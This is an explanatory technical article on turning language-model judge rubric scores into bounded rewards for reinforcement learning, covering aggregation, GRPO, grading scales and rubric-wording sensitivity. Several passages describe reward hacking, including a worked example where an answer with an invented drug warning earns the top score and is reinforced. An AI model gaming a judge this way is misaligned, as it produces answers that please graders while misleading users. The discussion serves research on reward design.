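# Rubric scores from a language-model judge as bounded rewards

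## How a rubric score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores rather than on examples to imitate. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. A language model's outputs are answers to prompts. A program can check the answer to a sum against the known result, but no comparable check exists for an answer about a patient's treatment. Since about 2025, researchers have often scored such answers by having a second language model grade them against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. The grade normally lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm uses it as the reward.

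The *policy* is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *judge* is the language model that grades those answers, also called the verifier or the grader in some papers. A *criterion* is one item of the rubric, which the judge usually marks as met or not met. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines the verdicts into one number, the *proxy reward*. Researchers train the policy to raise this number in the hope of improving its answers, whose quality nobody can measure directly at the scale of a training run.

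### One training step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop of this kind, built at the data company Scale AI. Before training, a strong language model writes a rubric for each prompt, using a reference answer. The medical set has about 20,000 prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Every criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common error to avoid).

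A training step then begins with one of these prompts. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, is an open model with about seven billion parameters. It samples 16 answers to the prompt, which differ because sampling is random. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, receives the prompt, an answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict. If it checks every criterion separately, it returns roughly 120 verdicts per prompt. Aggregation reduces these to one reward per answer, and the algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy's parameters. The next step samples answers from the updated policy.

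For the aggregation Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted fraction:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *k* the number of criteria. The weight of criterion *j* is $w_j$, and $c_j$ equals 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The numerator adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and the denominator adds up all of them. As long as every weight is positive, the result cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, whatever the policy writes. Dividing by the total also makes a reward from a rubric of seven criteria comparable with one from a rubric of twenty. (Negative weights break the guarantee at both ends: with two criteria weighted 5 and −1, scores can run from −0.25 to 1.25. Gunjal and colleagues avoided them in training by wording pitfalls positively, so that an answer gains by steering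 clear of the error.)

The same paper also tests a version without the formula. The judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to 0 to 1. This reward is also bounded, but the judge weighs the criteria internally, so nobody can inspect how it weighs them.

### A worked example

One question in the medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood (pH 7.05, base deficit 40 mEq/L). The usual formula, base deficit × body weight × 0.3, gives 780 mEq. In the reference answer, the initial dose is only about 150 mEq, because rapid full correction can cause harm.

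This example uses four of the rubric's seven criteria, with their weights from the dataset, and two invented answers. Answer A states the patient's weight and blood values, applies the formula correctly and recommends giving all 780 mEq within the four hours. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, but omits the formula and does not go through the patient's values.

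| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | not met |
| **Weighted fraction** | **17** | **8/17 ≈ 0.47** | **9/17 ≈ 0.53** |

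When the reward is a weighted fraction of rubric points, points for correct arithmetic can offset points lost on a dangerous dose, so a safer answer can earn only a slightly higher reward. The reward also does not indicate which criterion failed.

The margin also depends on the weights. In the training runs with this formula, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed numbers with one fixed value per label, 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.7 for important ones. Each of the two answers meets one essential and one important criterion, so each would score 1.7 out of 3.4, or 0.5, and the reward from these four criteria would not distinguish 150 from 780 mEq. The full rubric would still separate the answers because it also contains a pitfall about the risks of overcorrection.

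### From scores to an update

Whether a score of 0.53 is good depends on the prompt, so the algorithm uses the score to compute an *advantage*, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. Older algorithms train a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, instead uses the average reward of all the answers sampled for the same prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes a table of nineteen methods, of which eight use GRPO, more than use any other algorithm.

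For a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives the formula for an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the mean get a positive advantage, and answers below it get a negative one. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the answers score the same.

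If the group contains only answers A and B, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.029, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Under the alternative weights, both answers score 0.5, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

Now add a third answer, C. It meets all four criteria and scores 1.0, but it also contains an invented warning about a drug the patient does not take. No criterion covers invented warnings, so the judge deducts nothing. The mean rises to 0.67 and the advantages become:

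- −0.83 for answer A
- −0.58 for answer B
- +1.41 for answer C

Training now pushes the policy away from answer B, even though its text has not changed. Of the three answers, training reinforces C most strongly, including the warning it invented.

Over many training steps, the policy may pick up habits that raise the score without improving the answers, or while making them worse. This is called *reward hacking*. Researchers cannot detect it from the training reward, which looks excellent. They need a separate measurement, usually from a *reference judge*, which is a stronger judge or a panel of several that grades answers only for evaluation. A reference judge gives a better estimate of quality, but it is still a model and makes errors of its own. Not every experiment has one. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the policy and to grade its final answers on HealthBench,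 a set of medical conversations, though there the judge worked from rubrics written by physicians. Their other test, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has an answer key, so it gives a more independent check.

The update itself works on tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds its text. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm compares the token's probability under the changed policy with its probability under the policy that produced the answer, and calls the ratio ρ. It then maximises the average over all tokens and answers of

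$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

This term stops increasing once the token's probability has risen to 1 + ε times its original value, if the advantage is positive, or fallen to 1 − ε times that value, if the advantage is negative. The limit keeps a single batch of answers from changing the policy too far. It applies to the policy's probabilities and is unrelated to the bound on the reward, although both are called "clipping".

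Many training runs include a second restraint, the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model from which training started. It is zero when the two are identical. Shan and Shao give the usual objective for rubric training as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

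where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and β the price of each unit of distance. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the judge's verdicts are perhaps more trustworthy, and also limits what the policy can learn. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, explains that GRPO places this penalty in the loss and leaves the reward alone. The number that enters the comparison within the group therefore stays between 0 and 1. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) among it, so a bounded reward and a KL penalty do not always come together.

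### Why use a rubric at all

Developers have little need for a judge when they have an answer key or a test suite. A program compares the final number with the right one, or runs the code against its tests, and returns 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their formula, in which the rubric has a single criterion of weight 1 that a program can check. But most of what people want from a language model has no answer key. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the ancient world. Thousands of different answers would do, but one can still write down that there must be exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and that the language should stimulate curiosity. The number of artefacts is nearly as easy to check as a sum.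 Whether the language stimulates curiosity is a matter of taste, but the judge still returns a verdict on it.

Splitting up the question may also make the judge more accurate. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that language models did better at answering narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at rating a reply against a long policy all at once. They present this as an observation from their work at OpenAI, not a controlled result.

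The older solution for open-ended tasks is a learned reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair people prefer, and train a network to score the preferred one higher. The network then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Faults in the preference data are also laborious to correct. Mu and colleagues found that some of their annotators, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave an American hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Developers have to relabel the data or collect more to repair a fault like this, whereas they can repair a rubric by editing a sentence, once somebody has noticed the fault.

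The two kinds of score also differ in their arithmetic. A reward model usually learns from its two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, through the probability that the first answer is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The output has no natural limit, because training doesn't fix either end of the scale and certainty would require an infinite gap. A policy trained against it can keep finding answers that score higher, even above any score the reward model gave to its own training data. At some point, true quality may start to fall while the score still climbs (*over-optimisation*).

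A weighted fraction prevents that particular problem, because an answer that meets every criterion already has the highest possible score. But the bound does not ensure that the verdicts are right, and Answer C scored 1.0 despite containing a false statement.

### Origins, 2022 to 2025

Steering a model with written rules and AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful replies. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, and a language model used a principle to choose the better of two replies to a harmful prompt. The researchers mixed these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's score as the reward. The rules were explicit, but they reached the policy only through the preference model, whose score had no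 fixed range.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model, partly because a reward model trained on an early policy's answers becomes out of date as the policy changes. Instead, they had an off-the-shelf language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This gave them a bounded reward directly from a judge, although the judge gave one overall rating and had no list of criteria. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 74% of the time, and to those of a policy trained on a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size 60% of the time.

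Mu and colleagues came closer to a rubric in 2024. They broke OpenAI's rules for handling unsafe requests into yes-or-no propositions, among them "Response contains a short apology", and had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true. A weighted sum of these estimates went into the reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}=R_{\mathrm{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The features $\phi_i$ are probabilities, so their weighted sum is bounded when the weights are fixed. The total reward is unbounded because it also includes $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$, the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. On 518 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the grader's average accuracy ranged from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest.

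These propositions described types of reply and applied across many prompts. Rubrics written for a single prompt first spread as a way of testing models. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, which appeared in 2025. Also in 2025, Gunjal and colleagues, among others, turned such prompt-specific rubrics into rewards. Hiring physicians to write tens of thousands of rubrics for training would be too expensive, so a language model writes them from reference answers.

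### Who trains this way now

Lambert dates the spread of rubric training to late 2024 and 2025 and attributes it to better judges and more experience with AI-generated training data. He describes it as a frontier of training on AI feedback. He lists uses including instruction-following and "deep research" agents, which search for sources and write long reports. His slides on rubrics cite research papers for these uses but don't name companies, so it is hard to tell how much the method is used to train commercial models.

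In the studies by Mu and Gunjal, researchers at OpenAI and Scale AI trained models on rule-based or rubric scores, but a research paper is weak evidence about what goes into a company's products. Among the models in Shan and Shao's table, DR Tulu, a deep research agent, is trained with GRPO on rubrics that change during training. Step-Audio-R1.5, an audio model, also uses GRPO with written criteria, but its reward comes through a preference model, as in Constitutional AI.

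The most specific commercial example in Lambert's lecture is similar to rubric scoring. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its model Composer 2.5 with a judge that checks the model's work against a list of common bugs. When the judge finds one, it inserts a hint into the text, and the model learns to match what it would have written if it had seen the hint. In this part of the training, the judge's verdict produces a hint rather than a score.

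## The scale on which the judge scores

In the bicarbonate example, the judge marked each criterion as met or not met. It could instead have picked one of several described levels, given a number from 0 to 10, or assigned a probability to each of those numbers. These formats differ in how finely they distinguish between answers and how closely their grades follow human grades.

### From a verdict to a fixed range

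Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, built at the University of Pennsylvania. It accepts three types of criterion:

- A binary criterion counts 1 if met and 0 if not.
- An ordinal criterion has a few ordered levels, and the rubric's author gives each a value between 0 and 1, such as "Unclear" (0), "Somewhat clear" (0.5) and "Very clear" (1).
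- A nominal criterion has categories without an order. For the main type of error in an answer, "Factual error" and "Logical error" might both count 0 and "No error" 1.

Each option carries its own value, so the software can shuffle the options before the judge reads them. Shuffling matters because many judges favour options in certain positions.

A judge can also return an integer, for one criterion or for the whole answer. A program maps a rating *s* on a scale from *a* to *b* onto the range 0 to 1 by computing (*s* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). A 7 becomes 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 10.

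The fourth format is the probability-weighted average, of which the 2023 reward of Lee and colleagues is an early case. The weights are available because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it outputs a number. With ratings from 1 to 10, the average and a linear map onto the range −1 to 1 are

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y),\qquad r=\frac{s-5.5}{4.5}$$

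Suppose the judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, and gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. The two answers would tie if each were scored by its most likely rating, which is 7. Their average ratings are 7.1 and 7.4, which become rewards of 0.36 and 0.42. Lee and colleagues got useful rewards from a small judge by averaging its ratings this way. In their dialogue experiment, the judge was the same model as the policy before training, and people still preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time.

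The average level is not always more accurate than the most likely one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no text. On seven human-graded datasets with ordered levels, they compared the most likely level with the average, rounded to the nearest level. For the model Jev, the average matched the human label significantly more often on four datasets and never significantly less often. For Perplexity's Decider, it did better on two datasets and worse on two. Only the most-likely-level version could answer "cannot assess", so the comparison is slightly uneven. Rounding also discards the fractions, which a training reward could keep.

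Autorubric then combines the values into a score between 0 and 1. It divides their weighted sum by the sum of the positive weights and clips the result to that range. With criteria weighted 5 and −1, the lowest possible result is −0.2, which becomes 0. An answer that earns no credit therefore scores 0 whether or not it makes the penalised error.

Abstentions can distort the score more. When the judge cannot assess a criterion, the framework by default drops it from both the sum and the divisor. Answer A in the earlier example scored 8/17, or 0.47, because it recommended a dangerous dose. If it had been so vague about the dose that the judge abstained on that criterion, it would have scored 8/12, or 0.67, which is above the safer Answer B. The framework has stricter settings, including one that counts an abstention as a failure.

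### Which range agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the scales 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B, scored 150 items on all three scales, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The students waited about a week or more before grading the same items on a different scale, to limit what they remembered.

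The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which the researchers computed between the average human score and the average model score for each item. For two sets of scores on *n* items it is

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{MS_I-MS_E}{MS_I+MS_E+\frac{2}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)}$$

where $MS_I$ measures the variation between items, $MS_R$ the variation between the two panels and $MS_E$ the variation left over. The coefficient is 1 when the panels give every item the same score. An ordinary correlation would also be 1 if the models scored every item exactly one point too high, whereas the ICC would fall. The second measure was the average absolute gap between the panels, divided by the width of the scale.

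| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Response to a moral dilemma | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
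| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's reply | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Over all items, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. The average gap between their scores ranked the scales in the same order, at 11.1% of the scale's width for 0–5, 11.5% for 0–100 and 12.2% for 0–10. But on MT-Bench, the task closest to grading a chatbot's answers, 0–10 did best. With only 25 items per benchmark, differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence in either direction.

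Li and colleagues attribute the effect to calibration, meaning how raters spread their scores over a numeric range, but they did not test this explanation. In their data, part of the weakness of 0–10 seems to have come from the human raters. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. Among the six male students, agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10 and rose to 0.898 on 0–100, while among the six women it hardly changed between 0–5 and 0–10. Six graduate students are too small a sample for choosing a judge's scale.

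Agreement with the human panel depended more on the judge than on the range. On the 0–5 scale, agreement ran from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o, a gap more than four times as large as the one between the best and worst ranges. Changing the range did affect the grades themselves on subjective tasks. When the researchers compared each model's scores across the three scales, the average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 on MT-Bench.

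All raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment compared ranges and did not test how many levels a judge should have. It also measured agreement on fixed items, and no policy was trained on the scores. A scale on which the judge's scores agree well with people's for existing text may not give the best reward in training.

### Ties and unused levels

The number of levels matters in training because GRPO treats tied answers alike. Seven equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can produce only eight different rewards. If the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 10 instead, 71 are possible.

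In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two formats in GRPO training. They trained two policies, with about 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on the medical and science prompts that Gunjal and colleagues had released, sampling eight answers per prompt. The judge was either a model with three billion parameters or GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons between the formats.

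Yes-or-no verdicts left 26% to 38% of answer pairs tied, and in 3% to 8% of groups every answer tied. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Nearly all of the advantage came from the larger judge, with which they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, compared with three of eight for the small judge. The largest gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

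More accurate judging does not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with the consensus of three stronger models, and GPT-OSS-20B, the judge with which ratings helped most, was less accurate with ratings in all four settings. A somewhat noisier grade can plausibly still train better if it separates answers that a yes-or-no verdict would score the same. Ratings also looked more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but the measure is biased towards them because a change from 7 to 8 lowers agreement a tenth as much as a change from met to not met.

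Extra levels help only if the judge uses them, and the Autorubric paper reports a clear case in which it didn't. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with four ordered levels each for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity. The judge's level matched the reference label in only 38% to 58% of cases, although it was within one level in at least 85%. Most of its errors were ratings that were too high. It rated 31 of the 34 replies labelled "moderately helpful" as "very helpful", and agreed with the label on two. It rated 27 of the 28 conversations labelled "somewhat satisfied" one level higher, and none at that level. The judge was in effect using a single level for the better replies, so a reward built on this scale would give the same score to many replies it was meant to separate.

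The one yes-or-no criterion in that set, factual accuracy, matched its label 87% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding that binary criteria are more reliable in general, since a single criterion cannot show whether the format or the subject made it easier to judge. Both the conversations and the reference labels also came from a language model. On six of the seven human-graded sets in the decision-model comparison, the language-model judges placed texts lower on average than the human raters did, so the upward lean is not universal.

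The order of the critique and the verdict in the judge's output also matters. Many setups ask for a written critique first, on the theory that reasoning improves the decision. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the verdict first gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the small judge. They suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

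### One call or one per criterion

A judge can score every criterion in a single call, or a program can call it separately for each one. Autorubric makes separate calls by default to keep a good impression on one criterion from influencing the verdict on the next (the "halo effect" known from human grading). The drawback is that a rubric of seven criteria needs seven calls per answer instead of one, though the bill grows much less than the number of calls, according to Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of judges.

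Zhang and colleagues found that a single call per answer did somewhat worse in training, giving the better policy in six of 16 comparisons. It also lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings. The effect was largest for the small judge. When it saw the whole rubric, it marked more criteria as met at every position in the list, and the increase was much larger in the early and middle positions than near the end. On the science prompts, this removed much of the signal. For one policy, tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%, and groups with no differences rose from 3% to 34%. GPT-OSS-20B changed far less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a policy and judge of seven billion parameters each, each method gave the better policy in two of four comparisons.

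A team with a capable judge may therefore lose little by grading all the criteria together. Decision models also read the whole rubric in one request, and they are much cheaper. One such model, Jev, graded all nine sets in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison for about six cents, while the three language-model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much when they graded one criterion at a time. Across 27 comparisons with those judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The four in which it was less accurate all involved material with ordered levels. The study graded existing texts, so it is not known how well such a model would work as a reward.

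### A small training run with Autorubric

Rao and Callison-Burch also used Autorubric's score as the reward in a small training run. They took 402 prompts that test whether a model follows complicated instructions, with an average of 7.4 expert-written yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and held out 81 for validation. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash judged eight answers per prompt. The judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps, or five passes through the data.

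The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. The validation score also rose, from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. This is not over-optimisation as defined earlier, because the proxy reward itself fell. The paper does not establish the cause. The policy's measured KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.003 throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline. The policy's answers did become less varied, and their average length grew from 782 tokens in the third pass to 1,452 in the fifth.

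The gain at step 25 also calls for caution. The researchers chose that step because it had the highest validation score of the ten they checked, then reported the gain on the same 81 prompts, which tends to inflate it. The same judge supplied the reward and scored the validation answers, so the policy could have learned that judge's preferences. To test this, the researchers generated new answers from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). They call the check inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed, so it cannot separate dependence on the original judge from chance variation in the answers.

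## How the wording of a rubric changes the judge's score

A good judge would return the same verdict when a requirement is reworded or moved to a different place in the rubric, and its verdict should change when the requirement itself changes. Language-model judges sometimes change a score when only the phrasing differs, and sometimes return the same verdict when the requirement's meaning is reversed.

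Sensitivity to phrasing and insensitivity to meaning do different damage in training. A rubric's text usually stays fixed during a run, so sensitivity to phrasing biases the scores toward what that wording favors, and the run doesn't show what another wording would have rewarded. GRPO removes part of this bias because it compares answers graded on the same text. If a wording raises all 16 scores in a group by 0.1, every advantage stays the same. But if it changes the order of the answers, the policy learns something different. Insensitivity to meaning is more serious because the judge then rewards answers that don't meet the criterion.

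### When only the phrasing changes

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale test of rewording at the freelancing company Upwork. The researchers took existing judge prompts for six kinds of task, from yes-or-no questions about dialogue to ratings of factual correctness, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, then graded material from 12 datasets using both the original prompts and the paraphrases. There were 33 combinations of task and dataset, which made 825 conditions in total. The researchers set the judges' temperature close to zero, so random sampling had almost no effect.

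One paraphrase replaces the prompt "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators rated whether pairs of prompts set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The example suggests that the average was not higher because some paraphrases slightly change the task. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful judge might reasonably change a few verdicts.

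The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement between the prompts, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each prompt's verdicts were assigned at random in their usual proportions. Correcting for chance agreement matters for rubric judges, which often give one verdict far more than the other. If two prompts each return "met" 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of answers by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of only 0.44.

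When the judges graded the same items five times with an unchanged prompt, agreement between runs (κ) was 0.89. Across paraphrases of the prompt, κ fell to an average of 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task and model, although the paper's headline figure is 0.24. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. Judges were most consistent across paraphrases when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when they rated the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). For factual correctness the average was 0.47, but GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.85.

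Sampling temperature can also cause such disagreement. In the same stability check, raising the temperature to 0.7 cut κ to 0.39 with no change to the prompt. Repeated verdicts from a judge at that temperature may therefore differ about as much as a nearly deterministic judge's verdicts differ across paraphrases.

Rewording the prompt changed many individual verdicts but left overall accuracy about the same. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best prompt's correlation with the ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. A developer who compares two wordings only by their agreement with people could conclude that the choice doesn't matter, even though the two wordings would lead the judge to reward different answers.

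Rankings were less predictable. Subasic and colleagues had a judge compare four models under all five wordings. On one dialogue task, the order never changed. On factual correctness in SQuAD v2, a question-answering set, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the wording. GRPO also depends on how a judge ranks answers, but the study did not train a policy, so it does not show how much of the effect would carry over to GRPO training.

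There is little evidence on newer judges. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on 400 examples and found that the two agreed well on objective tasks (κ = 0.82) but poorly on summaries (0.25). They take this as a sign that the problem persists in newer models. But the test measures whether the two models agree, not whether GPT-5.1 changes its verdict when the prompt is reworded.

### Fixing one reading of the rubric

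*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of rubric wording. GPT-4o-mini graded four collections of human-scored texts (student essays, essays by learners of English, summaries, and sentences generated from structured data) with the original rubric, a version in reversed order and a paraphrase. In the paper's illustration, the reversed version lists the score levels from 1 up to 5 instead of 5 down to 1. The paraphrase changes "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning", which is close in meaning but arguably a little stricter.

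Methods that gave the judge the raw rubric tended to show larger shifts in their agreement with human scores. The shifts were smaller on the sentences from structured data, where the rubric is short and simple. The most stable results generally came from RULERS, the researchers' own system, which works in three stages:

1. A language model converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist. The system stores this checklist and uses it unchanged for every text.
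2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the quotations really occur there.
3. A regression model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, maps the results onto the scale that the human raters used.

Hong and colleagues removed the stages one at a time to see which mattered. They measured agreement between judge and human with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. Without the fixed checklist, kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on the student essays and from 0.61 to 0.55 on the structured-data set, with smaller or similar losses on the other two datasets. Most of these differences are no larger than about two standard errors. The full system did much better than asking GPT-4o-mini for a score directly, which reached 0.46 on the student essays, or 0.54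 after the same mapping onto the human scale. However, the full system used more than three times as many tokens per essay.

Two wordings of a rubric can agree equally well with human scores and still disagree about particular texts, as the Upwork study showed, so steady agreement with human scores is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Keeping the checklist fixed also preserves whatever interpretation of the rubric the first conversion produced. That may still be worthwhile for a training run, since at least every answer is judged by the same interpretation and a person can inspect it beforehand.

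*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, tested six sets of rubrics, each produced by a different method and meant to apply across many prompts. It calculated the rank correlation between scores under the original wording and under paraphrases. A value of 1 would mean that rewording never changed the order of the answers. The most stable set reached 0.70 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. That set was not the most resistant to deliberate exploitation, so stability under rewording doesn't guarantee that a rubric is hard to game.

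Another remedy is to word the prompt in several ways and combine the scores. On one of their datasets, Subasic and colleagues raised the correlation with human ratings from about 0.43 for single prompts to 0.54 by averaging all five. Keeping only the cases in which more than half of the prompts agreed gave 0.63, but partly because this removed hard cases, and a training run needs a score for every answer. The average is easier to use as a reward, though it takes five times as many judge calls. The researchers acknowledge that asking the same question five times might have produced some of the same gain.

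### When the meaning changes and the verdict does not

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict on the same answer when the criterion is reversed. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and used answers from Gemma (7 billion parameters) and LLaMA (8 billion). Mistral-7B rewrote the physicians' criteria to demand the opposite, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then graded each answer against both versions. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with LLaMA's.

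| Verdicts on the criterion and its reversal | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In nearly all the failures, therefore, the judge marked both versions as not met. It may have been rejecting criteria almost regardless of their content. But some of those double rejections could be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a scan and its reversal requires the answer to advise against one, an answer that never mentions scans fails both. A correct judge is certain to give opposite verdicts only if the reversal is a strict denial, such as "does not recommend a scan". The counts don't distinguish correct double rejections from mistaken ones, so the flip rates may make this judge look worse than it is.

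A companion experiment largely avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, Qwen passed only the answer meant to meet the criterion in 37.7% of cases, passed only the other answer in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Overall, 59% of the answers meant to meet a criterion passed, as did 40% of those meant to violate one. Some of the errors may be Mistral's, since small models don't always follow instructions, although the researchers checked these pairs by hand too. Even so, a reward from this judge would carry little information about any single criterion.

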